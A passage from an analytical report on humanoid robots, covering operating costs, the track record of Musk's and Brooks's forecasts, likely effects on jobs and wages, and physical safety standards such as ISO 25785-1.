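| Robot lasts one year | $9.00 | $27 |
| Price of $200,000 | $16.33 | $49 |
| One supervisor for two robots | $17.00 | $51 |

At a price of $30,000, the supervisor costs more per hour than the robot. Cutting the price by two-thirds therefore saves less than making the robots reliable enough for one person to supervise 50 of them.

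The result for a robot working at human speed is probably too favourable, because a faster robot needs rescuing more often. If it still fails at the same share of tasks, supervision still costs $9 per human hour of output, and the total falls only from $15 to $11.

The example also leaves out some running costs. Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which would add $2 per robot-hour and raise the $15 figure to $21. Electricity adds about three cents. Hands wear out in less than a year of heavy use, according to Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), but high-end Chinese hands now sell for around $1,490 each. Replacing a pair every year would cost 60 cents per robot-hour, assuming hands at this price can do the work.

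The AI itself could cost much more. In early 2025, Todd estimated its cost at up to $10 an hour, falling by a factor of three each year. At $10, the cost of matching an hour of human work in the example rises from $15 to $45. In tests by Jia and colleagues, using GPT-6 Astra to control robot arms cost roughly $20 to $45 an hour. A robot that runs its model on its own chip avoids most of this expense.

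### Published estimates and actual prices

The consultancy Roland Berger projects that an advanced humanoid will be priced at $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035 and cost about $2 an hour to operate. If the robot worked 5,000 hours a year for three years, its purchase price alone would come to $1.33 to $2 an hour, so the $2 estimate leaves little or no room to pay supervisors. The estimate is also for an hour of the robot's work, not for the amount of work a person does in an hour.

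Todd's long-run estimate is even lower, at under $1 an hour and possibly under 20 cents. He assumes that each robot costs $2,000 to $10,000, works around the clock for three years and needs no supervisor.

J.P. Morgan's published figures are harder to compare. In August 2026 it put the cost of a humanoid at less than $10 an hour, against about $30 for a warehouse worker, according to Key4biz. In November it said humanoid costs were nearing parity with labour costs, according to Reuters. Both could be true if the robots work at about a third of human speed, because a robot that costs $10 an hour would then cost $30 to do what a worker does in an hour.

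Agility is already quoting prices for its next Digit robot, which will rent for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or sell for about $200,000 plus fees, Crowe reports. According to Khaberni's *أول موظف لا يطلب راتبا ولا إجازة.. حلم الشركات يتحول إلى واقع*, Agility compares the rental with human labour costing about $200,000 a year and assumes two ten-hour shifts a day, or 120 hours a week. On that schedule, with the deployment fee spread over five years, Digit costs about $17 an hour and human labour about $32. Digit would have to work at a little over half of human speed to break even, or at nearly two-thirds if one $30-an-hour supervisor looked after ten robots.

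Renting a robot costs more per hour of work when it works fewer hours. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, an analysis for the venture capital firm Dynamo, estimates that Digit's rent is about $49 an hour in a warehouse that runs one shift five days a week. Sankar puts warehouse labour at $24 to $28 an hour, so Digit would have to work roughly two shifts a day to match that cost, even if it worked as fast as a person.

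Agility charges this much partly because the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000. It aims to cut that to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Between those two volumes, the cost would fall by about 24% with each doubling of output, close to the 20% that Todd assumes. Todd took his figure from solar energy, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 20%, a robot that costs $100,000 when makers build 10,000 a year would cost about $10,000 at 10 million a year, the top of Epoch's plausible range for 2030. But in a sudden surge, a shortage of reducers could keep prices high until suppliers caught up.

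Someone also has to pay for the robots before they earn anything. Agility has an order to rent out 1,000 robots, whose parts would cost about $150 million today. Sankar calculates that each robot would take about 21 months to earn back the cost of its parts. The customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots start work, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one at full price.

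Agility expects to have about 7,000 of the new robots at work in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. To reach 25,000 while replacing robots after five years, it would have to build an average of about 5,000 a year between those years. That is half the volume at which it expects parts to cost $30,000. On its own schedule, Digit may therefore not be that cheap to build until the mid-2030s, unless other manufacturers' orders lower the price of parts sooner.

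## How earlier forecasts have fared

Agility's schedule runs to 2035, and Tesla's nearest targets are for 2027. Some dates that companies announced earlier have passed, as have the dates of some of their critics' predictions.

### Musk's dates for Optimus

Elon Musk has the longest record of forecasts. *Musk wants to start selling Tesla’s A.I.-powered humanoid robot next year* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that in March 2022, when Tesla did not have even a physical mock-up of Optimus, he promised a prototype by that December and said moderate series production might start by the end of 2023. The prototype came early, walking onto a stage without a tether at the end of September (Fortune, 2022).

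Useful work and outside sales have taken much longer. Musk gave dates for both in April 2024, as reported in *Tesla Humanoid Robot Optimus Could Launch in 2025* (Evans, 2024) and *Tesla could start selling Optimus robots by the end of next year* (Reuters, 2024). Three months later he pushed both back, according to *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024).

Musk's best-known target, 10,000 robots in 2025, comes from an earnings call transcribed in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025). He called it Tesla's internal plan and said the company would probably miss it. He expected several thousand robots and was confident they would be doing useful things by the end of the year.

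It is unclear how many Optimus robots Tesla has built. Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025), citing The Information, reported that Tesla had built a few hundred nearly eight months into 2025, against a target of 5,000. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026) quotes Musk telling investors in January 2026 that Tesla had "several hundred units deployed". But when an investor asked for the number on that call, Musk gave none, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). He said Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it "in a material way". Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) notes that Tesla had announced in June 2024 that two robots were working autonomously in a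 factory.

| Musk or Tesla's statement | Expected | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Prototype by December 2022 | Shown in September 2022 | Hetzner, Fortune |
| March 2022 | Moderate series production, possibly by the end of 2023 | High-volume lines started by October 2026 | Hetzner, Infobae |
| April 2024 | Useful factory tasks by the end of 2024 | No material use by January 2026 | Evans, MarketBeat |
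| April 2024 | First sales, possibly by the end of 2025 | Missed; outside deliveries now due at the end of 2027 | Reuters, Teslarati |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026, "hopefully" | Outside deliveries now due at the end of 2027 | Morris, Teslarati |
| January 2025 | Several thousand useful robots in 2025 | A few hundred built by August; no material use | Steiner, Quartz, MarketBeat |
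| January 2025 | Outside deliveries, perhaps in the second half of 2026 | Now due at the end of 2027 | Steiner, Teslarati |
| January 2026 | Start of production before the end of 2026 | Met | Electrek, Infobae |

In April 2024, the first outside sale was expected within 20 months. In October 2026, it was still expected to be about 14 months away, so the expected wait had shortened by only about six months in two and a half years.

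Most of the dates that Musk has met or nearly met were for a prototype, a building or the start of a production line. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 and reached that rate the following summer, according to Fortune (2026). Musk complains that journalists ignore projects that finish early, such as Tesla's Shanghai factory. The dates he has missed by a year or more depended on a finished design or on a machine that could work unaided. In 2019 he predicted more than a million driverless Tesla taxis by the following year. In January 2026 he said that well over 500 Tesla taxis were carrying paying customers, and only some of those in Austin ran without a safety monitor.

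A service that starts late can still grow quickly, as Tesla's driverless taxis did. In January 2025 Musk expected them to carry passengers in Austin with nobody else in the car by June, but the first such rides for the public came in January 2026. By October the cars had driven nearly two million miles without supervision, after eightfold growth in a single quarter, according to a company update in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026).

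Other robot makers have made fewer forecasts whose dates have passed. Adcock has already replaced his 2026 target for unsupervised housework with an easier one for 2027. The deadline for 1X's promise to make its first home deliveries in 2026 is the end of December. Brooks mentions a company head who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, while the production path that Epoch AI considers plausible reaches at most 7.5 million worldwide by the end of that year.

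### Brooks's predictions from 2018

Brooks published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has reviewed it every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he says one reason was that people at the time feared all manual labour was about to disappear.

His predictions about robots have held up so far. He said that no robot before 2028 would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or carry a parcel from a van and put it inside the front door. In mid-2026 he had seen no solid demonstration of either. He also said that nobody before 2026 would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. Figure's test in 30 rented homes came after his review, but it covered three chores rather than getting around a whole house.

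This record is less impressive than it looks, because most of the predictions give a "no earlier than" date, which can be proved wrong only if the event happens sooner. Brooks would be equally right about care robots if they arrived in 2029 or in 2090. His record therefore shows that he has rarely been too pessimistic, but not that his dates are accurate.

In 2026 he also scored seven predictions whose dates had not yet arrived, including the ones about care and parcels. His reason for those two was that he had seen no real progress in at least eight of the ten years. He is probably right about robots that lift people out of bed, since getting one into use by 2028 would require a lot of testing. But that record is weak evidence about the next two years when the AI that controls robots is improving within months.

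Brooks judges his predictions about driverless taxis unevenly. He predicted that they would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and by "driverless" he meant cars that needed no human help. He now counts services whose remote staff can step in, which makes the prediction easier to disprove. He also predicted that no driverless taxi in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, offers something close to that in San Francisco, so this prediction may already have failed if remote help is acceptable here too. Brooks leaves the question open. He has some evidence on his side, since a Waymo recently left him somewhere other than his house despite more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

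Overall, he thinks he was slightly too optimistic. He expected at least one major city to reserve an area for driverless cars by 2031, but now doubts that will happen. He also thinks his dates for people on Mars were much too early.

### What driverless cars suggest about robots

Forecasters most often compare robots to driverless cars because both combine AI with a machine that can hurt people. In 1987 Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car that had driven on a motorway near Munich. He says people began to see the idea as practical only after the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. He rode in one of Google's cars on a Californian highway in 2012, and Google's service opened to the public in 2020.

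The forecast this gives depends on which of these stages matches RT-2, the first VLA, from 2023.

| Stage that RT-2 is taken to match | Years from there to the public service of 2020 | Equivalent date for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Munich talk, 1987 | 33 | 2056 |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 13 | 2036 |
| Brooks's highway ride, 2012 | 8 | 2031 |

This history can therefore support either the middle camp or the one that expects the change to take decades. RT-2 handled objects in a lab, which seems closer to the self-driving demonstrations of 1987 or 2007 than to a driverless ride on a public highway. But AI research now has far more money and computing power than it had in those years.

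The dates in the table are for the first public service, and growth took longer. Six years after launching its service, Waymo is licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. It served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Its early rival Cruise suspended operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it closed the following year. In May 2026, Waymo stopped driving on freeways because of safety incidents.

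Robots in factories and warehouses have several advantages over driverless cars. A robot that drops a tote usually does little harm, whereas a car can kill someone. Musk notes that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year and most of those deaths get no press coverage, while a minor scrape involving a driverless car makes headlines. Before Tesla releases its cars widely, it therefore wants them to be far safer than human drivers.

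A warehouse owner can also level the floor, fence off an aisle and buy identical totes. Taxi companies have to accept the streets as they are, and Brooks knows of no city, except perhaps Singapore, that has considered clearing an area for them. Regulation is usually simpler indoors too. A factory owner can put a robot behind a barrier without the process Tesla had to go through to offer even supervised self-driving in Europe, which involved the Dutch regulator and then a vote by a committee of EU countries.

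These advantages shrink when a robot walks among people. Industrial robots must have a stop button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. Robots also have to do many more things than cars. Musk guesses that a humanoid has about 1,000 times as many uses and will eventually need at least ten times as much computing power for training. Cars and roads already existed when engineers began to automate driving, while humanoid makers are still trying to build hands that last. Robots that do routine work behind a barrier will therefore probably spread faster than driverless taxis did, but robots that do general work in homes could easily take longer.

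Driverless taxis also show that remote help can fail when many machines need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars can treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and waiting cars blocked junctions. One operator can look after 50 humanoid robots only if they rarely need help at the same time, and a power cut or a bad software update could leave them all stuck together.

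### Forecasts that were too slow

Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, January 2024) called people who doubted driverless taxis "ultimately validated", because the authorities had ordered such cars off the streets. Less than three years later, Waymo was licensed to run thousands of them in San Francisco. The column also quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner, but investment and progress sped up instead.

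Researchers also underestimated how soon general language models could control robots. The three objections that Isola cites have fared differently:

- **Speed.** For the claim that language models respond too slowly, Isola cites a 2025 paper by Pollini and colleagues on robot navigation. The models are still slow, but this matters much less for an arm on a table, which can wait, than for a robot that has to balance.
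- **Spatial reasoning.** Fei-Fei Li's objection has weakened the most. Leading general models beat specialised ones at understanding space in the RoboColiseum tests, though they still misjudge positions.
- **Physical understanding.** Yann LeCun's objection has more left in it, because the same models lost at opening doors and pouring, although those tasks also test fine control.

The sceptics were often right about a weakness and wrong about how much it would prevent. Holson made a similar mistake about simple grippers.

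These cases suggest that AI models have recently done well in tests sooner than people predicted, while machines have taken longer than predicted to do dependable work for customers. The sample is small, and striking mistakes get more attention than forecasts that came true. But both errors could easily happen again, since a model can improve in months, while robot hands, repair services and customers' trust take years to develop.

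### Combining delays with fast progress

To estimate the chance that Tesla will deliver Optimus to outside companies by the end of 2027, a forecaster can start with the record of Musk's earlier forecasts and then adjust the estimate for recent progress.

Tesla has missed three targets for its robots: doing useful factory tasks in 2024, selling to outside customers by the end of 2025, and having thousands of robots working in 2025. Three attempts are too few to conclude that the chance of meeting such a target is zero, so a standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That gives one success in five attempts, or 20% (odds of 1 to 4).

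The recent evidence is better. Tesla started its production line before the end of 2026, as planned in January, and AI control of robots improved quickly during the year. The forecaster has to judge how much more likely this news would be if Tesla were going to meet its date than if it were going to miss it. If she decides on three times as likely, she multiplies the odds by three:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 = \frac{3}{4}$$

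Odds of 3 to 4 are a chance of 3 in 7, or about 43%. Fast progress has roughly doubled her estimate, but a delay is still more likely than not. The answer depends heavily on how she judges the news. A factor of 1.5 would give 27%, and a factor of six would give 60%. A very high factor would be hard to defend, because better test scores don't show that the hands will last.

Past delays give a rough estimate of how late the robots might be. Series production took about 55 months from Musk's 2022 statement instead of 21, or 2.6 times as long. Taxi rides in Austin without a safety monitor took about 12 months instead of five, or 2.4 times as long. In October 2026, 14 months remained until the first outside deliveries were due. If that wait stretched by the same factors, the deliveries would come in the second half of 2029.

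These estimates apply only to Tesla. Unitree already ships thousands of robots a year, so its delivery dates are more credible. For any company, a first delivery would only begin a customer's trial. If the forecaster gave a robot delivered by the end of 2027 a one-in-four chance of doing routine paid work within a year, the chance of both delivery by then and such work would be about 11%.

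## What the timelines would mean for jobs and wages

A welder spends part of the day joining metal and the rest moving heavy parts, climbing ladders and checking finished work. Robots have welded for decades, but replacing the welder means automating the other tasks too. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) compares the cost of robots and people across American occupations. 최's *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (2026) reports that automating the welder's other tasks as well would cost about five times as much as the person. People who pack goods by hand have a less varied job. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that robots could do 97% of it and would cost $45,400 a year, compared with $49,000 for a person.

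When robots take over only one task, the effect on employment depends on demand. Suppose 100 warehouse workers each spend half their time carrying totes, and robots take over all the carrying. The remaining work would require only 50 people. If lower prices brought in 50% more business, the warehouse would need 75 people. It would need all 100 only if business doubled.

Wages could rise or fall at first. Each remaining worker handles more goods and may be able to ask for more money, but former colleagues may compete for the same job. Once a robot can do the whole job, its cost limits the wage. In the earlier example, where robots do an hour's worth of human work for $15, few employers would pay a person much more than that.

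### How much work robots could do in principle

Anthropic estimates that physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours and that today's robots can do about three-quarters of them, or 34% of all hours. Its definition of a robot includes any autonomous machine that senses and acts, such as a driverless vehicle. Taxi drivers top its list of exposed occupations, and most others in the top ten also operate vehicles. Much of this potential therefore depends little on humanoid robots.

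The 34% also depends on employers rebuilding workplaces to suit the machines. According to El Español, robots can do about half of all physical work only in surroundings designed for them, such as an assembly line. They can do another 24%, or about 11% of all working hours, in less controlled places, from tidy warehouses to public roads.

*Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey Global Institute report by Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), estimates that robots could do the work that takes up 13% of working hours. That is close to the 11% that remains of Anthropic's 34% without purpose-built sites, though the methods differ, so the agreement may be partly luck. The report also counts welding among the jobs that robots could mostly do, which shows how much the answer changes when cost is included.

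Workers whose jobs robots could do earn $22.88 an hour, against $52.97 for those in unexposed jobs. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, found a similar pattern by matching 16 robot capabilities with the abilities that 774 occupations require. Pile-driver operators were the most exposed and university teachers of foreign languages the least. Across 22 broad groups of jobs, the ranking was almost the reverse of the one for AI without robots. Office workers who retrain as builders or electricians to escape AI may therefore find robots entering those jobs later, a risk that the Economist editorial in Infobae also raises.

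Sartor and colleagues had a language model judge how closely each capability relates to each human ability. Such scores can be unreliable. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) found that when three models rated the same tasks for exposure to AI, their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Robot scores may be more dependable, since *Assessing AI and Robotics Exposure in the New Zealand Labour Market* (Ball) found strong agreement among ten models. Sartor and colleagues treat their results as a ranking and an upper bound because they left out cost, regulation and whether the robots exist yet.

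How soon robots could replace workers depends heavily on how fast robot prices fall. Anthropic finds that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling by 3% a year, as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. By then prices would be about 70% lower. But one Chinese company's humanoids became 72% cheaper in two years, according to Infobae. Those humanoids are mostly used for performances and research, so they are a poor guide to the price of a robot that can pack boxes all day, and setting up a site for robots also costs money. Still, 40 years looks too long if prices for working robots fall even a quarter as fast as that company's did.

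Some barriers to automation would remain even if robots were cheap. SHRM's *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* (2026) finds that automation of all kinds already does at least half the work in jobs that make up 20% of American employment. Only 5.1% of employment is in such jobs that also have no non-technical barriers, such as customers who prefer to deal with a person. The consultancy Oxford Economics considers a fifth of American jobs highly vulnerable to automation over the next two decades, according to CBS News' *20% of U.S. jobs are highly vulnerable to robots and automation*. The firm's economist said in Audacy's *Up to 20% of U.S. jobs are vulnerable to automation* that this doesn't mean companies will automate those jobs within five years.

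### How many people's work a robot fleet could do

Three million robots that each work 5,000 hours a year would work 15 billion hours in total. At a third of human speed, they would do as much as people do in 5 billion hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the robots would do the work of 2.5 million people. Each robot would therefore do about five-sixths of one person's work, despite its longer hours.

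Yee and colleagues estimate that about 40% of American workers spend more than half their time on physical tasks. That is about 64 million of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs. The same share of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would be about 1.4 billion people. The true number is probably higher, because farming employs a larger share of people in poorer countries.

| Robots at work | People whose work they could do | Share of mostly physical US jobs, if all the robots were there | Share worldwide |
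|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 170,000 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 3 million | 2.5 million | 4% | 0.2% |
| 7.5 million | 6.3 million | 10% | 0.4% |
| 30 million | 25 million | 39% | 1.7% |

The first row is about one year's output at the rate Epoch AI assumes for the end of 2027. Even if the one-to-two-year forecasts are right about what robots will be able to do, new humanoids could hardly affect national employment by then. Only existing machines with better software could affect it that soon. The third row is the most robots that Epoch's plausible path would produce by the end of 2030. That would be a large change for the United States if it got most of them, which is unlikely because China makes nearly all humanoids. Thirty million robots would have an obvious effect on a country that bought many of them.

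If robots worked at human speed, all these numbers would triple. The table leaves out the people who look after the robots and assumes that every robot has useful work for 14 hours a day.

### What earlier robots did to employment

Most studies of robots and employment are about industrial arms. In 2017, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets that depended to different degrees on industries adopting robots. According to Center for Jobs' *Evidence That Robots Are Winning the Race for American Jobs* (2026), a repost of press coverage from the time, they found that each robot eliminated up to six local jobs, and that wages fell by up to 0.75% for each additional robot per thousand workers. In the version they published in 2020, the fall in wages was 0.42%.

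Applying these numbers to humanoids would be a mistake, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also warns. An industrial arm can displace several people because it often works faster than they do. At six jobs per robot, three million humanoids would eliminate 18 million jobs, about seven times as many as they could do at a third of human speed.

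Studies of individual companies look more encouraging. Acemoglu et al. (2025) found that Dutch firms that adopted robots produced about 15% more than similar firms without them and employed 4% more people. They also cite a Finnish study in which investment in advanced equipment did not harm low-skilled workers. But the Dutch figures mean that adopters used about 10% fewer workers per unit of output than similar firms. The share of the adopters' income that went to workers also fell by about five percentage points. If the adopters' extra sales came from competitors, those competitors may have cut more jobs than the adopters created, which could explain why a whole area can lose jobs while its firms with robots are hiring.

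Anthropic finds that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. Imports and other kinds of machinery affected many of the same jobs, so robots may have caused only part of these declines.

General-purpose robots might harm workers more than industrial arms did. A car worker who lost a job to a welding arm could look for work in a warehouse or on a building site, where the arm was useless. A robot that can learn new tasks could eventually do those jobs too, and it could enter many industries at once. Barclays' *Equity Gilt Study 2026* (2026) is more hopeful because more than 60% of employment in 2018 was in roles that did not exist in 1940. But those roles had 78 years to appear, and robots might be able to do some future physical jobs as soon as those jobs are created.

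### What forecasters expect for American workers

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) collects forecasts of employment by occupation. On 5 December 2026, 38 forecasters expected the number of labourers and movers, a group that includes many warehouse workers, to be 1.8% lower in 2030 than in 2025. Forty-nine forecasters expected a fall of 6.5% by 2035.

| Group | Change by 2030 | Change by 2035 | Middle half of the 2035 forecast |
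|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers and movers | −1.8% | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% |
| Janitors and cleaners | −2.1% | −2.8% | −16.8% to +6.8% |
| Construction workers | +2.5% | −0.7% | −16.3% to +11.6% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| All workers | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |

Metaculus forecasters evidently expect AI to affect software developers more than robots affect labourers who move boxes, but they have become more pessimistic about the labourers. An earlier snapshot of Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* showed a rise of about 2% for labourers by 2030 and a fall of 3.5% by 2035. The forecasts include every cause of change, such as recessions and conveyor belts, so robots account for only part of the predicted change.

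Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* gives some of the forecasters' reasons. One thinks it almost inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Another points out that eliminating all seven million of these jobs would take a lot of robots. At the speed assumed above, it would take about 8.4 million, more than Epoch's plausible path would produce for the whole world by the end of 2030. Both forecasters could be right, because the expected fall of 6.5% is about 460,000 jobs, which about 550,000 robots could do.

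The wage forecasts suggest that workers would get little of the gain in productivity. Forecasters expect output per hour to rise by 27.5% between 2025 and 2035, but the median hourly wage to rise by only 3%, presumably after inflation. According to the Economist editorial, robots will make many goods and services much cheaper, while land will stay scarce and may become far more expensive. A warehouse worker might then spend less on furniture but have more trouble paying rent.

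### Layoffs, labour shortages or fewer openings

People who expect rapid displacement often compare workers to horses. RethinkX's *How will my industry be disrupted by AI humanoid robotics* makes this comparison and says the working horse lost its role within fifteen years. A report by Senator Bernie Sanders warns that AI and robots could eliminate 100 million US jobs within a decade, according to Tech.co's *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade*. It mentions a factory in China where the manufacturer Foxconn replaced 60,000 workers with robots. The 100 million includes office jobs, but even if only a third of the total were physical jobs, replacing those would take about 40 million robots working at a third of human speed. Production would have to surge until well after 2030 to build that many, and the robots would have to do far more than they can now.

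Others expect robots to fill jobs that nobody is available to do. Josh Bersin's *US Workforce In 2035* (2026) cites official projections that the American labour market will grow by only 3.5% between 2025 and 2035 while the economy grows by 22%, so each worker would have to produce about 18% more. Bersin expects labour shortages. Ageing countries with shrinking workforces would have a stronger reason to buy robots.

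Robots may not ease the worst labour shortages first, though. An ageing country needs more nurses and carers, but Anthropic finds that today's robots can do little of a nurse's work even in highly controlled surroundings. Robots would more likely free up warehouse workers, some of whom might retrain as carers. Filling vacancies with robots also removes a reason to raise wages, because employers who can't find staff usually have to offer better pay. Governments might also admit fewer migrants if robots could pick fruit and lay bricks, as the Economist editorial suggests.

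The most likely early effect may be fewer job openings. If people work for about 45 years, roughly one in 45 retires each year, or about 155,000 of the seven million labourers and movers. Until robots take over work faster than that, employers as a group can leave posts empty instead of laying people off. To exceed that rate, they would have to add nearly 190,000 robots a year to these jobs alone. J.P. Morgan forecasts that America will produce more robots than that in 2030, but many of them would do other work. Labourers also leave for reasons other than retirement, which gives employers more room to avoid layoffs.

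Ten years without hiring would shrink the occupation by about 22%, almost the same as the pessimistic end of the Metaculus range for 2035. So even that decline could happen without mass layoffs nationally, although a single warehouse could replace its staff in a year. A hiring freeze would mainly hurt young people looking for a first job. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes a past case in which stable employment hid the fact that an occupation had closed to newcomers. If the change took several decades, as Brooks expects, young people would have time to train for something else.

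### New jobs around the robots

Robots also create work. If one person looks after ten robots, three million robots each working 5,000 hours a year would need about 750,000 full-time supervisors. The net loss would then be 1.75 million jobs instead of 2.5 million. But as the robots improved, each supervisor could look after more of them, and at 50 robots each, only 150,000 supervisors would be needed. Operators abroad could do some of this work remotely.

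Recording training data is unlikely to employ nearly as many people. The filming people do for Figure in a year amounts to only about 9,200 full-time jobs, and Figure will need fewer recordings of a task once its robots have learned it. Jobs repairing robots and preparing sites for them should last longer, because robot hands wear out and warehouses keep changing.

### Policies proposed for robots

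Bill Gates has suggested reserving some jobs for people. Unlike payments to laid-off workers, this would protect young people's chances of entering an occupation. But it could do harm if governments reserved the wrong jobs. In a country with too few carers, for example, keeping robots out of nursing homes might leave older people waiting for help.

Sanders has proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with robots. The effect of a robot tax would depend heavily on how it is charged. In the earlier cost example, a tax of $2 per robot-hour would add $6 to the cost of work a person does in an hour, because the slow robot needs three hours to do it. The tax on a robot that worked at human speed would be only $2 for the same output, although that robot threatens more jobs. Charging for each displaced worker would avoid this problem, but it would be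 hard to enforce against a company that stopped hiring instead of laying people off. The law would also have to define a robot broadly enough to include Amazon's fixed arms, or companies could avoid the tax by buying machines that don't look like people.

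## What the timelines would mean for safety

Even a few robots can hurt the people who work near them, so injuries could come well before any effect on national employment. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with an accident at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979, when a machine that fetched parts from shelves killed a worker. A jury later awarded $10 million over the death of a Michigan car worker, according to *Products Liability In Robotics* (The Legal 500, 2026).

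### Why the usual protections don't suit humanoids

Factories mostly protect people from robot arms by keeping the two apart. A fence surrounds the arm, and a switch on the gate stops the arm when somebody goes in. Where people have to work closer to the arm, engineers limit its speed and force, or install scanners that stop it when a person approaches. Every arm also has an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors. These protections can fail when people use them in unexpected ways. In 2019 an American worker went inside a machine to fix a laser and closed the interlocked door, and the arm ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

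Nearly all of this assumes that a robot without power is harmless. A two-legged humanoid that loses power can fall on someone, and some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 80 centimetres as it topples releases about as much energy as a 64 kg sack falling one metre.

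Makers are therefore replacing the sudden stop with a controlled one. Neura's 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Digit 5 can sit down. But a controlled stop takes time, and a person may still be approaching. Engineers usually assume that a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres a second, so an arm that stops in half a second has to start stopping when the person is 0.8 metres outside its reach. A humanoid that took two seconds to sit would need 3.2 metres, plus room to fall if it failed to sit.

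The other difficulty is that nobody can inspect all of a learned controller's movements in advance. An engineer can run a welding arm's program slowly and check every point on its path, because the arm will repeat that path exactly. A VLA works out new movements from each set of camera images, and one household chore can involve thousands of joint targets. Evidence of safety therefore has to come from long periods of testing.

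Showing that a robot is safe takes a lot of testing. If a robot works for $N$ hours without a serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ per hour, at 95% confidence. Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours. Even if they have never seriously hurt anyone, the true rate could be as high as one serious injury every 22,000 hours, or about nine a year in a warehouse with 100 robots working one shift. It is probably far lower. But earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so their record is weak evidence of how safe they would be beside people, and a new AI model would make that record less relevant.

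One safeguard is a separate, simpler system that watches the robot and can overrule the learned controller. Nvidia has announced a system that interprets sensor data and stops a humanoid when conditions are unsafe. Before such a system can replace a fence, engineers have to show that it almost never fails. They call a system that passes this check *safety-rated*. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts when a person comes close, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. But the company's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

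### The rules in late 2026

ISO, the international standards body, revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including limits on force, and added guidance on cybersecurity. It does not solve the problem of robots falling over. When BSI, the British standards body, consulted on a new standard, it explained that the existing ones all exclude industrial robots that have to balance.

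| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that must balance | In use |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Industrial workplaces | Revision in final approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Homes and other non-industrial places | Committee draft in June 2026 |

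The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to any robot that needs active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. ISO limits it to workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, and plans a second part on installing such robots. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028. That would be three years after the project's approval, a pace she calls fast for a standard.

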